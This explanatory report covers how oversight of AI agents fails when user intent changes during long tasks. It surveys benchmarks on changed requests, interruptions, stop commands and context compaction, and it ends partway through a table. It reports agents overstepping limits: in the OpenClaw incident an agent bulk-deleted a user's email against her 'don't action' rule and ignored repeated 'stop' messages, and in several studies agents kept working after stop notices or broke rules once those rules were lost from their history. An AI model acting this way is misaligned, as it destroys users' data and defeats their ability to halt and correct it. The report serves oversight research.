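# How oversight of autonomous AI agents can fail to follow changing human intent

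## Delegating work to an agent, and how intent can change along the way

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits, an agent keeps reading files, changing records and sending messages until the task looks finished, often with nobody watching. People give agents the sort of work they might give a colleague and, as with a colleague, they sometimes change their minds before it is finished.

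Oversight of an agent means the ways people monitor, limit and stop it. Most of these compare the agent's actions with something people decided earlier, such as an instruction, a rule or a list of permitted commands. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that disobeys, but it is much less clear that it can catch one that follows an instruction its author no longer wants carried out.

### How an agent runs

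An agent is built around a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt, the text the model reads, from general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use a service. If the response is a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model responds with a message instead, and control returns to the user only at that point. Codex also has a built-in planning tool that the model uses to write a list of steps and update it as it works.

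Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the text in its prompt, so an instruction affects the next step only if the prompt still contains it. The prompt keeps growing because each step adds its results, but the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, is limited. A single turn may include hundreds of tool calls, which Bolin warns could exhaust the window. The software then has to replace the history with something shorter, a process called context compaction.

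Users can interrupt an agent while it works. In Claude Code, a similar agent from Anthropic, one key stops the work at once, and a typed correction reaches the model as soon as the current tool calls finish, according to the company's *How Claude Code works*. But the user has to be present and have a reason to intervene. When a run lasts two minutes, the person who asked for it is probably still there, and a change of mind will usually come before or after the run. Agents can now run for hours, and Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes people who leave them working overnight. As a run gets longer, the agent has to make more choices based on the same request, while the user may still be involved only at the start and the end.

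### The principal

The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and whose intent governs the task. Intent is what the principal wants the agent to do, and not to do, at a given moment, whether or not anyone has said it.

The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for other people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential statement of American common law, defines an agent as acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. That control continues after the work begins. *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, by the legal scholar DeMott, explains that a principal can give interim instructions and can end the agent's authority, even if doing so breaches a contract. An AI model is not a person in this legal sense, so the rules do not simply carry over, but they are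 still useful because lawyers have had to work out what happens when a principal's wishes change halfway through a job. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, *at the time of taking action*, that the principal wishes it to act that way, given what the principal has communicated, so a belief that was reasonable only when the job was assigned is not enough.

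It is harder to decide how much of a person's intent an agent should try to infer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, which includes looking well beyond the literal request. It distinguishes a principal's immediate desires from the final goals behind them and from background standards that the principal might not mention even if asked. It also warns the model against assuming too much about what somebody "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On this view, an instruction is sometimes only weak evidence of intent.

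### A weekend of account closures

On Friday, a manager tells an agent to close inactive customer accounts over the weekend, adding "ask me before closing any large account". On Saturday, she speaks to a client by phone and agrees to keep its accounts open. The client has several inactive accounts, some large and some small.

The model's first tool call might fetch every account without recent activity. The model then plans from that list and looks up each account, either closing it or setting it aside for a question. The manager did not say how long an account must be idle, whether an automatic interest payment counts as activity, or whether "large" refers to the balance or to the customer. The agent decides these points itself and may apply its decisions to hundreds of accounts. If the phone call takes place at noon on Saturday and the manager returns to her desk at nine on Monday, the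 agent may work for up to forty-five hours from instructions that the call has made out of date. Some of that work may be hard to reverse. Claude Code saves copies of files before editing them so that users can undo the edits, but Anthropic notes that this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases.

Other people can also change what the agent should do. The manager's employer may freeze all closures until an audit ends. The head of compliance may need certain accounts for an investigation. In a product that many staff share, the person who types a request may not be the one who configured the agent. Anthropic's constitution partly addresses this by distinguishing users from operators. Operators are the companies or individuals who build on Anthropic's models, and they usually give their instructions in the system prompt, a block of standing text at the start of the conversation.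 Under the constitution, the model should treat an operator rather like a manager or employer, and assume that the operator is not following the conversation live.

A colleague with authority fits neither role neatly. Suppose the head of compliance sends an email saying that the closures must stop, and the agent finds it while searching the manager's inbox. Under the constitution, the model should treat instructions inside emails, documents and tool results as information to weigh, not as commands it must obey. This is sensible, since anyone can write an email. Similarly, under the Restatement an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal", and on Friday the manager designated nobody. So the agent can be right to distrust the email even when it expresses a genuine change of intent from someone fully entitled to make it. In a related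 case, when text in a user's message purports to come from the operator, Anthropic allows the model to be less wary if the text asks for more caution. A request to leave an account open would seem to be a request for more caution.

### Three kinds of change

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, give a compact way of writing down a changing task. They treat the user's intent as a set of goals, *G*, which the user edits by adding a goal, deleting one, or replacing one with another. On Friday the manager's set is:

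*G* = {close inactive accounts; ask before closing any large account}

The phone call replaces the first goal with "close inactive accounts, except this client's". This matters for oversight because there are two copies of the set of goals, one in the manager's mind and one in the agent's prompt, and changing one doesn't necessarily change the other.

A stated change is a change of intent that the principal tells the agent about. For example, the manager hangs up and types "leave this client's accounts open". Both copies of the intent should now agree. The remaining danger is stale intent, an earlier version of the intent that still steers the agent after the principal has replaced it. Friday's instruction stays in the history when Saturday's arrives, because the loop adds new text after the old. Even when a user changes Codex's permission settings during a conversation, the software generally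 appends a new message and leaves the earlier one in place, because an unchanged opening lets it reuse earlier computation. The agent's plan can also preserve the old instruction. If the agent has already copied the client's account numbers into a list of accounts to close, it may keep working from that list. Zhang and colleagues point out that conclusions and plans that depend on an old goal can outlast it.

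A lost instruction is one that still holds but that the agent or its reviewer can no longer see. Here the manager's copy of *G* stays complete, but her "ask me" rule disappears from the agent's history during the weekend, and on Sunday the agent closes a large account without asking her. Something very similar happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told her agent to ask for confirmation before acting, and this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Goldman reports that on Yue's real inbox, the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything while she ran to the computer to stop it.

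An unstated change is a change of intent that nobody has told the agent about. On Saturday, the manager makes her promise to the client but doesn't tell the agent. The agent's prompt is complete and in order, and the instruction to close the accounts is as clear as it was on Friday. Her "ask me" rule may save the client's large accounts, because the agent will ask before closing them and she will answer with her promise in mind. That would be partly luck, since she wrote the rule with account size in mind. The rule does not protect the client's small accounts.

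Software agents already have a version of this problem with facts. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives an example from a small online shop. An agent reads a file that sets the threshold for free shipping at 100, and somebody then lowers it to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no. Claude Code partly addresses this problem for files by adding a note to the conversation when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. An agent gets no such note about a promise made on the telephone unless the manager or her client writes it down somewhere the agent will look.

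The law of agency draws a similar distinction. A principal who revokes an agent's authority must give notice, and the revocation takes effect only when the agent receives it. But authority also ends without notice once the agent "should reasonably conclude" from the circumstances that the principal would no longer consent. A human assistant at the next desk might overhear the call or see the client's name in Monday's diary, while the AI agent has only a database and a list. If it has no such clue, by the standard for human agents it would still be acting with authority when it closes the small accounts, even though the manager would have broken her promise.

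Researchers who simulate changing intent often have the simulated user state the change. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026), which studies agents that keep track of a request over time, builds shifts of intention into its test conversations and assumes that the user describes the shift right after the agent's first follow-up. This is a reasonable way to study how an agent updates, but it means the agent never has to deal with a change the user hasn't stated.

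### How this differs from goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time, even though nobody has changed it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models manage a simulated share portfolio with a fixed goal, such as cutting emissions, and exposed them to news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit. All four drifted to some degree, though the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

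*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) later found that most newer models kept to their goal under that pressure in the same share-trading simulation, but that several drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already done so. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily dropped constraints that opposed values such as security and privacy, but were much slower to drift away from those values.

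In the weekend example, goal drift would mean that the agent starts closing active accounts, or stops asking about large ones, while the rule is still in its prompt. A lost instruction differs because the text of the rule is gone. When intent changes, whether or not anyone tells the agent, the failure is nearly the opposite of drift, because the agent keeps pursuing an objective it should give up. Training an agent to resist all pressure against Friday's instruction could plausibly make it worse at accepting a new one on Saturday.

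One experiment by Menon and colleagues falls on the border between goal drift and stale intent. They let a model pursue profit for fifteen steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without sending a message to announce the switch. Some models changed course at once, while others kept pursuing profit. The researchers class the second response as goal drift, but it fits stale intent better because the agent was still following a goal that its principal had replaced.

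### The mechanisms of oversight

Several mechanisms might protect the client's accounts, depending on whether they can detect any of the three changes in time. The agent's record of its instructions, held in the conversation history and in files of standing rules, should keep the principal's words available to the model. Learned preference models use the user's earlier behaviour to estimate what they want, so that the agent can infer what nobody stated. A permission rule, set in advance, allows a type of action, forbids it or requires the agent to ask first. An approval prompt asks a person to allow one proposed action before it runs. An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. In escalation, the agent or its reviewer stops and refers a decision to a person. Intervention means that a person corrects, redirects or stops the agent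 without being asked. Audit logs record what the agent did so that people can reconstruct it afterwards.

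## What happens when the user changes the instruction during a task

A change of intent should be easiest for an agent to follow when the principal states it. Suppose the manager gets off the phone on Saturday and types "leave this client's accounts open". To keep the accounts open, the model has to receive the message in time and work out what the whole request now means. The agent then has to deal with anything it has already done under the old request.

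### When the message arrives

An agent in the middle of a run does not read a new message at once. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists how to handle such a message among the design decisions for the software around a model. The software can hold the message until the current turn ends, pass it to the model at the next step, or refuse it if the turn is about to end. A turn runs from the user's request until the software hands back control, so the manager's turn could last the whole weekend.

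Claude Code passes on a correction between tool calls, but Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, queues the message by default, according to xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts*. Users can change a setting so that the agent receives the message at the next step of the running turn, or press a key combination to cancel the turn and send the message immediately. With the default setting, the manager could type her correction, see it accepted and go home, but the agent would read it only after it had finished closing accounts.

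### Editing a set of goals

Zhang and colleagues write the three ways of editing the set of goals *G* as follows:

- Add(*g*) puts a new goal into the set, giving *G* ∪ {*g*}.
- Delete(*g*) takes a goal out, giving *G* ∖ {*g*}.
- Replace(*g*, *g′*) swaps one goal for another, giving (*G* ∖ {*g*}) ∪ {*g′*}.

The manager's message on Saturday is a Replace. It leaves the agent with two instructions, to close inactive accounts except this client's and to ask before closing any large account. If on Sunday she adds "send me a list of what you closed" and drops the rule about large accounts, the agent's instructions are then to close inactive accounts except this client's and to send her a list of what it closed.

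Editing *G* is easy, but the agent also produces files, plans and conclusions from the goals in it. By noon on Saturday it may have searched the database and saved a file with the numbers of 400 accounts to close, three of which belong to the client. The file follows from the goal that the manager has just replaced, but it isn't a member of *G*, so none of the edits removes it. It contains only account numbers, so the agent can't tell from the file that it is out of date. To follow the change properly, the agent has to know which of its plans and conclusions depended on the old goal, and redo them.

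### Measuring the cost of a changed request

Zhang and colleagues published the IntentFlux benchmark in September 2026 to measure how well models handle edits like these. They took tasks with existing marking schemes, including coding, maths, database queries and summaries, and split each into small goals. They then wrote conversations that depart from the original task but return to it by the end, so that the original marking scheme still applies. A model plays the user, and may give a wrong value and later replace it, or impose a constraint and later withdraw it. The researchers kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the mark. At the end, the simulated user asks for the answer without restating the current request.

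Eight models attempted the same 125 tasks, once with the final task stated directly and again in conversations at three levels of difficulty. The harder levels contain more superseded values and more withdrawn constraints. These are the shares of tasks that earned full credit:

| Model | Stated directly | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
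| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Claude Opus 4.7 went from 74 fully correct tasks to 23. The figures in the first column look low partly because 42 of the 125 tasks ask for summaries or descriptions of data, which very rarely get full credit. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full credit on those 42, but it solved 79 of the other 83 when it received them directly and 33 in the hard conversations.

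Long conversations could be difficult for models even if the user never changes anything. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B the complete final task in the first message, then padded the conversation with confirmations that nothing had changed until it had as many turns as the changing version. On a scale that allows partial credit, the model scored 0.778 when it got the task in a single message, 0.734 in the padded conversations and 0.469 in the changing ones, so length explains only a small part of the loss overall. Maths was an exception, with the score falling from 0.952 to 0.667 in both kinds of conversation. The padded version also gives the model everything at the start, so the gap between 0.734 and 0.469 probably reflects the difficulty of learning a request piece by piece as well as the difficulty of discarding old pieces.

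Some failures occurred even though the agent had stopped pursuing the old goal. When the simulated user deleted a goal, agents often correctly left it out of the answer but still got the task wrong. In tasks that required a tool call, a common mistake after a replacement was to put the new value in the wrong field. In the weekend example, the equivalent would be an agent that understands that one customer's accounts are exempt but enters the exemption for another customer.

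*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used a similar method and found smaller losses. Over a conversation with six changes, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths problems and from 86% to 80% on software tasks. A few other models scored zero on the software tasks, at least some of them because they used up their allowed tool calls, mostly on searching the code. Part of the difference from IntentFlux probably comes from the tests, since Tack and colleagues' conversations have up to seven turns, while hard IntentFlux conversations averaged 37 when Zhang and colleagues calibrated them.

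The kind of change also matters. Tack and colleagues separated revisions, in which the user corrects a detail, from switches, in which the user moves to a related job that shares some details with the last one. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on maths after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. When asked at the end of each turn what the user currently wanted, the older GPT-5.1 answered correctly 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% with two switches. The manager's message on Saturday is a revision, so a current model would very likely understand it. It would be a switch if she told the agent to stop closing accounts and write a report on them for the auditors, using the same definition of "inactive".

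### Keeping a list of what still applies

If a model loses track of which requirements still hold, another model could keep a list of them. StateForge, a system by Zhang and colleagues, does this. After each user message, a tracker model updates a list of active requirements, keeping what the user said separate from what the agent concluded from it. When a requirement no longer applies, the tracker removes it and the conclusions based on it. The software then inserts the list just before the user's latest message, and the agent reads it along with the whole earlier conversation.

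In the weekend example, the tracker should record "close these 400 accounts" as a conclusion drawn from "close inactive accounts", and drop both when the manager's message arrives. Dropping them only changes the text the model reads. If the agent has saved the account numbers in a file, the file stays unchanged until the agent rewrites it.

On medium-difficulty conversations, StateForge raised the average score of Qwen3.5-122B from 0.367 to 0.467. Two existing systems that shorten the conversation without checking which parts are still valid scored 0.354 and 0.392. (The 0.469 in the length comparison comes from a different run, so those figures don't match these.)

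The researchers then replaced the tracker's list with the true final intent, and the score rose to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 that the model reached when it got the same tasks in a single message. The tracker's mistakes therefore accounted for about 0.08 of the loss, and about 0.23 remained even with a perfect list. The prompt still contained the entire old conversation, and the superseded text apparently still affected the answers. Tack and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller scale. Restating the full current request to GPT-5.5 at every turn raised its accuracy on database queries after switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the task came in one message.

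The gain may not come from StateForge's structure. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two plain recaps of the conversation that used the same number of model calls and amount of text. The better recap scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference well within the noise. Most of the gain may come from reminding the model of the current request.

Users can do some of that themselves. In a further test, an agent worked with live tools on 100 tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel. Changes of intent lowered its partial-credit score from 0.697 to 0.594, but the score was 0.720 when the simulated user restated the complete request at the end. The share of tasks with full credit was 0.19 in all three cases. The manager would therefore do better to write "close inactive accounts except this client's, and ask me before closing any large one" than to send only the exception.

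### Corrections in the middle of a run

In most of these tests, the user finishes changing the request before the model has to answer. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents already at work. Their benchmark, InterruptBench (April 2026), contains 165 tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, they let the agent carry out the initial request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to 60% of that count, inserted a message from the user and let the agent continue. The message was an addition (a missing detail), a revision (the correction of a mistake) or a retraction (the removal of a constraint).

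To see how quickly agents adapt, the researchers counted successes by the number of actions taken after the message:

SR(*k*) = (1/*N*) × (number of tasks with *τ* ≤ *k*)

*N* is the number of tasks, and *τ* is the number of actions the agent took after the interruption before it achieved the updated request. SR(10) is the share of tasks it completed within ten actions after the interruption.

All six models date from 2025, and today's models would probably do better. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions of an addition to the instruction and 55% within thirty. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, reached 23%. For every model, the completion rate rose quickly up to about ten actions and then flattened, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then seldom did so later.

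Zou and colleagues also judged runs that never received the message against the updated request. This shows how much the message mattered, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the numbers of successful tasks out of 165 were as follows:

| Type of message | Agent never received it | Agent received it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 22 | 91 |
| Revision | 4 | 89 |
| Retraction | 50 | 85 |

After a revision, an agent that misses the user's message almost always fails. After a retraction, it often succeeds anyway, because an answer that meets the stricter request may also meet the looser one. For example, a user who asks for the cheapest blue kettle and then says the colour doesn't matter will still get the right answer if the cheapest kettle of any colour is blue. In these cases the message mainly saved effort, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average run from about 20 actions to 12.

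InterruptBench's retraction results are a poor guide to the weekend case, because a retraction in that benchmark relaxes a requirement. The manager is instead withdrawing permission to close certain accounts, and an agent that misses her message will do something she no longer wants.

An agent can register a change and still not follow it, as happened in one of the map tasks. The user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the journey should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the website's form, so the agent reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent edited the form and recalculated the route before answering. Like the manager's file of account numbers, the form carried an old assumption forward outside the conversation.

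The effect of timing depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through, while DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 30% to 24%. Capable models could apparently use the work they had already done. But Zou and colleagues wrote their messages so as not to invalidate earlier progress, which a real change of mind often does invalidate.

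### Work the agent has already done

By the time the manager's message arrives, the agent may have closed one of the client's accounts. Understanding the new request perfectly will not reopen it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them:

- An idempotent action changes nothing in the outside world, so there is nothing to undo. Looking up an account is idempotent.
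- A reversible action has an exact inverse. The agent can delete a file that it created.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but the agent can make amends, for instance by sending a correction after a mistaken email. Closing an account would belong here if staff can reopen it and apologise to the client.
- An irreversible action allows neither, or only at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that has no backup.

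Zhai and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". Even a better model cannot unsend an email. If an agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, somebody has to put it right. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can no longer fully satisfy the new request. They conclude that the way to reduce these problems is to change the tools or the order of the work. For example, the manager's company could give the agent a tool that marks accounts for closure on Monday instead of closing them immediately.

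They also propose a procedure, the Revision Absorber, to limit the avoidable damage. When a change arrives, it looks for the agent's earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. If that is step *i*, it returns the agent to step *i* − 1, reverses or compensates for everything from step *i* onwards as far as possible, and has the agent plan again from there. They prove that returning to this point minimizes the avoidable damage, assuming that going further back never reduces it and that idempotent and reversible steps don't interfere with the new plan.

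The assumption about harmless steps looks doubtful in the weekend example. Suppose the agent has taken five steps when the message arrives:

1. It looks up the inactive accounts.
2. It saves the file of 400 account numbers.
3. It closes an account belonging to another customer.
4. It closes one of the client's small accounts.
5. It closes an account belonging to a third customer.

The earliest conflict is step 4, so the Revision Absorber reopens the client's account. It also reopens the account from step 5, which the agent was right to close, because the rule covers every step after the conflict, including those the change didn't affect. It doesn't correct the file from step 2, which still includes the client's other two accounts, because saving a file is reversible and the search considers only compensable and irreversible actions. Those accounts will stay open only if the model detects,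 when it plans again, that the file is out of date.

To test the procedure, Zhai and colleagues built StreamBench, a set of three simulated office jobs: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. They compared five ways of responding to a change, running each one 144 times on the model DeepSeek-V3. A separate copy of the same model scored the outcome from 1 to 5.

| Response | What the agent does | Quality | Completed actions discarded |
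|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Has the revised request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Full Restart | Undoes what it can and begins again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Revision Absorber | Returns to just before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Naive Absorber | Adds the change to the request and carries on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore | Disregards the change | 1.99 | 0 |

The Revision Absorber did about as well as a full restart and discarded far less work. The difference is partly due to the test's design, because the change always arrived right after the first action it contradicted, so the agent usually had to undo only one step. In a simulation with no real model, where the change came after every consequential step, the Revision Absorber discarded 2.1 actions, while a full restart discarded 7.7.

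The Revision Absorber's advantage in quality is less certain. When Zhai and colleagues varied the proportion of tools that were idempotent or reversible, it beat the Naive Absorber at only one of the four levels they tried. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the Revision Absorber scored 2.07, while ignoring the change scored 2.08.

The Naive Absorber appends the user's message to the history and keeps going, much as an ordinary agent does. This worked well when the user asked for something extra, scoring 3.63. When the user narrowed the request, as the manager's message does, it scored 1.92, not much better than the 1.69 for ignoring the user altogether. The score was low because the agent had already broken the new limit, such as a cap on the budget.

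### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

If the manager sees the agent closing the wrong accounts, she may want it to stop. She can type "stop" as a message for the model to read, or she can use a control that ends the loop. Because the software carries out the model's tool calls, the model can't start any new actions once the software quits. A message works only if the model notices it, treats it as an authoritative instruction, and puts it ahead of the unfinished task.

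*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents stop when told to partway through a task. The agents had to check a server's health by running a few commands and then write a summary. After the first or second command, a notice told them to issue no more commands and report back. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old models, did not stop in any of 40 runs. In 20 of those runs, the notice came at the end of a command's output, and no agent mentioned it. In the other 20, it came as a message in the conversation, and every agent mentioned it but finished the remaining checks anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice was in the command output.

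Munirathinam then tested six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, on a simulated task. When the agents received only the notice requesting that they stop, they did so in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them with Gemini. When the surrounding software checked for the notice and ended the loop itself, all 120 runs stopped. Munirathinam acknowledges that this result was guaranteed if the software worked, so the test mainly confirms that it did.

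The 23% figure needs careful interpretation because the notice arrived in a tool's output. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions in tool output as information, so an agent that carries on may be doing what its developer intended. An agent has much more reason to obey a stop message typed by the user. Munirathinam's evidence on messages in the conversation itself comes from the 20 runs with two old OpenAI models, which is too little to predict how a current agent would respond to the manager.

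Some products enforce a stop when the user types certain phrases. OpenClaw, an agent controlled through chat messages, aborts its current task when it receives "stop", "please stop", "do not do that" or one of several similar phrases. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the phrase must be the whole message. If the manager typed "stop, that client is staying", the software would presumably pass the sentence to the model as ordinary text. The user also needs to be able to reach the control. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which the owner of the OpenClaw agent that deleted an inbox says she couldn't stop it from her phone.

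An enforced stop may not halt everything the agent has started. In Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, Ctrl+C cancels the current operation and clears queued messages, but a file write already in progress will finish, according to GitHub. In Claude Code, Ctrl+C cancels the current response, and a separate key combination kills the helper agents running in the background. Joshi tested his own program, Crewroom, by pressing Ctrl+C during a 30-second command. The program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect. If the command had been closing an account, the manager would have read that the agent had stopped, but the account would still have been closed.

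Joshi's rules for a proper stop therefore also cover the software around the model. After a stop, the software should start no new tool, withdraw any open approval prompt and stop the agent's helpers. If it leaves a prompt on the screen, a late click on "Allow" can still run the action. The software should also tell the model accurately what happened. Suppose the agent is waiting for permission to close another customer's large account when the manager stops it to add her exception. Some software will record the unanswered prompt as a refusal that the model should not retry. When she restarts the agent, it will treat that account as one she has decided to keep, although she had made no decision about it.

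## How standing instructions are lost when an agent's history is shortened

In the failures described so far, the agent can still read its instructions. Over a long weekend, the manager's agent may also lose the text of the instruction "ask me before closing any large account", although she still wants it to ask. This usually happens during context compaction, when the software shortens the agent's history.

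### What happens during compaction

The software starts a compaction when the history gets close to the model's limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as:

ℓ(*H*) ≥ *α* × *L*

Here *H* is the history, ℓ(*H*) is its length in tokens, *L* is the most tokens the model can read at once, and *α* is the fraction of *L* that triggers compaction. If *L* is 128,000 tokens and *α* is 0.8, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. Most agents start compaction when the history reaches 90 to 95% of *L*, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

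The software then sends the history to a model, usually the same one doing the task, and asks for a summary. The model decides what to leave out, so the wording of the request matters. The default request in Anthropic's *Compaction*, which documents a service for developers who build agents, asks for anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention restrictions the user has set.

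The software replaces the messages with their summary, so the model's next response depends on the summary and whatever comes after it. A rule left out of the summary has no more effect on later steps than one the manager never gave. The next compaction summarises that summary, so the rule returns only if the manager repeats it or the software supplies it from somewhere else, such as the system prompt or a file the agent rereads.

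Suppose the manager's agent reaches its limit on Saturday night. The summary might read:

> Task: close inactive customer accounts. 230 of 400 closed. Remaining account numbers are in the saved file. Next step: continue from number 231.

Everything in the summary is true, and the agent can resume work immediately. On Sunday the agent reaches a large account and closes it without asking. The summary also omits the manager's Saturday message about leaving the client's accounts open. The agent had understood that change, but after the compaction it goes back to following Friday's instruction.

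### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Summer Yue, the Meta safety researcher whose agent deleted her email in February 2026, had given it a rule much like the manager's. She asked the agent, OpenClaw, to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison describes the screenshots she posted, which show the agent running commands to delete email in bulk, with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued until she killed its processes on her Mac mini.

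Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction. But she was not completely sure. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed one. The agent later admitted "I violated it", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but this is weak evidence about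 the cause because Yue had just told it what it had done.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages that Yue sent during the deletions. A likelier reason is that OpenClaw recognised fewer stop phrases at the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters told her that a plain "stop" was one of those phrases. A test version numbered for the day after her post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but the new phrases match two of her messages. Before the update, the software probably passed both messages to the model as ordinary text.

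Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. Their agent, running on the model gpt-oss-120b, had to review an inbox and suggest deletions without acting. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, it received a scripted message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted email in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the rule against acting in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 2 of them. The summary omitted the rule in the other 75, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those. An agent that has lost a rule often doesn't break it, so a user who sees no violation can't conclude that the agent still has the rule.

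Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One possible reason for the remaining deletions is that a summary can also change the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam email, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

### How often summaries keep a rule

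For their main test, Wang and colleagues studied what they call side constraints, which govern how an agent does a task and can be removed without changing the main goal. An example is "Ask me before closing any large account." They sorted these constraints into five categories: the actions an agent takes, the information it reveals, the process it follows, its preferences between equally good answers, and the form of its output.

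They wrote three constraints in each category and put each of the 15 into the first user message of 50 long histories, for 750 cases per condition. The histories came from chats, tool use and online research, and most were about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, another model judged whether the constraint was still there.

On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost none, since the constraint was in the first turn. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the condition. In the tool-use histories, some methods kept about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the history grew. Constraints near the end were generally kept more often than those at the start, where the manager gave her rule.

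The average of 17% may be too pessimistic for ordinary use. Wang and colleagues made each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably assume that a remark in the first one no longer applied. But results were also poor in histories where an agent had worked on real software requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints from those requests.

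### What agents do without the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each run began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did routine work before receiving a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Seven models from different families each attempted nine tasks three times in every condition, for 1,323 runs in total.

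When the full history contained the rule, no agent broke it in 189 runs. After compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs. Agents that were never given the rule broke it in 47% of runs, so compaction had removed well over half of the rule's effect. Three models then judged by majority vote whether 81 of the compacted histories still contained the rule. Agents never broke it in the 18 cases where it was still there, and broke it in 40% of the 63 where it wasn't.

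The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Chen had three models work from each other's summaries, and these are the percentages of runs in which the agent broke the rule:

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
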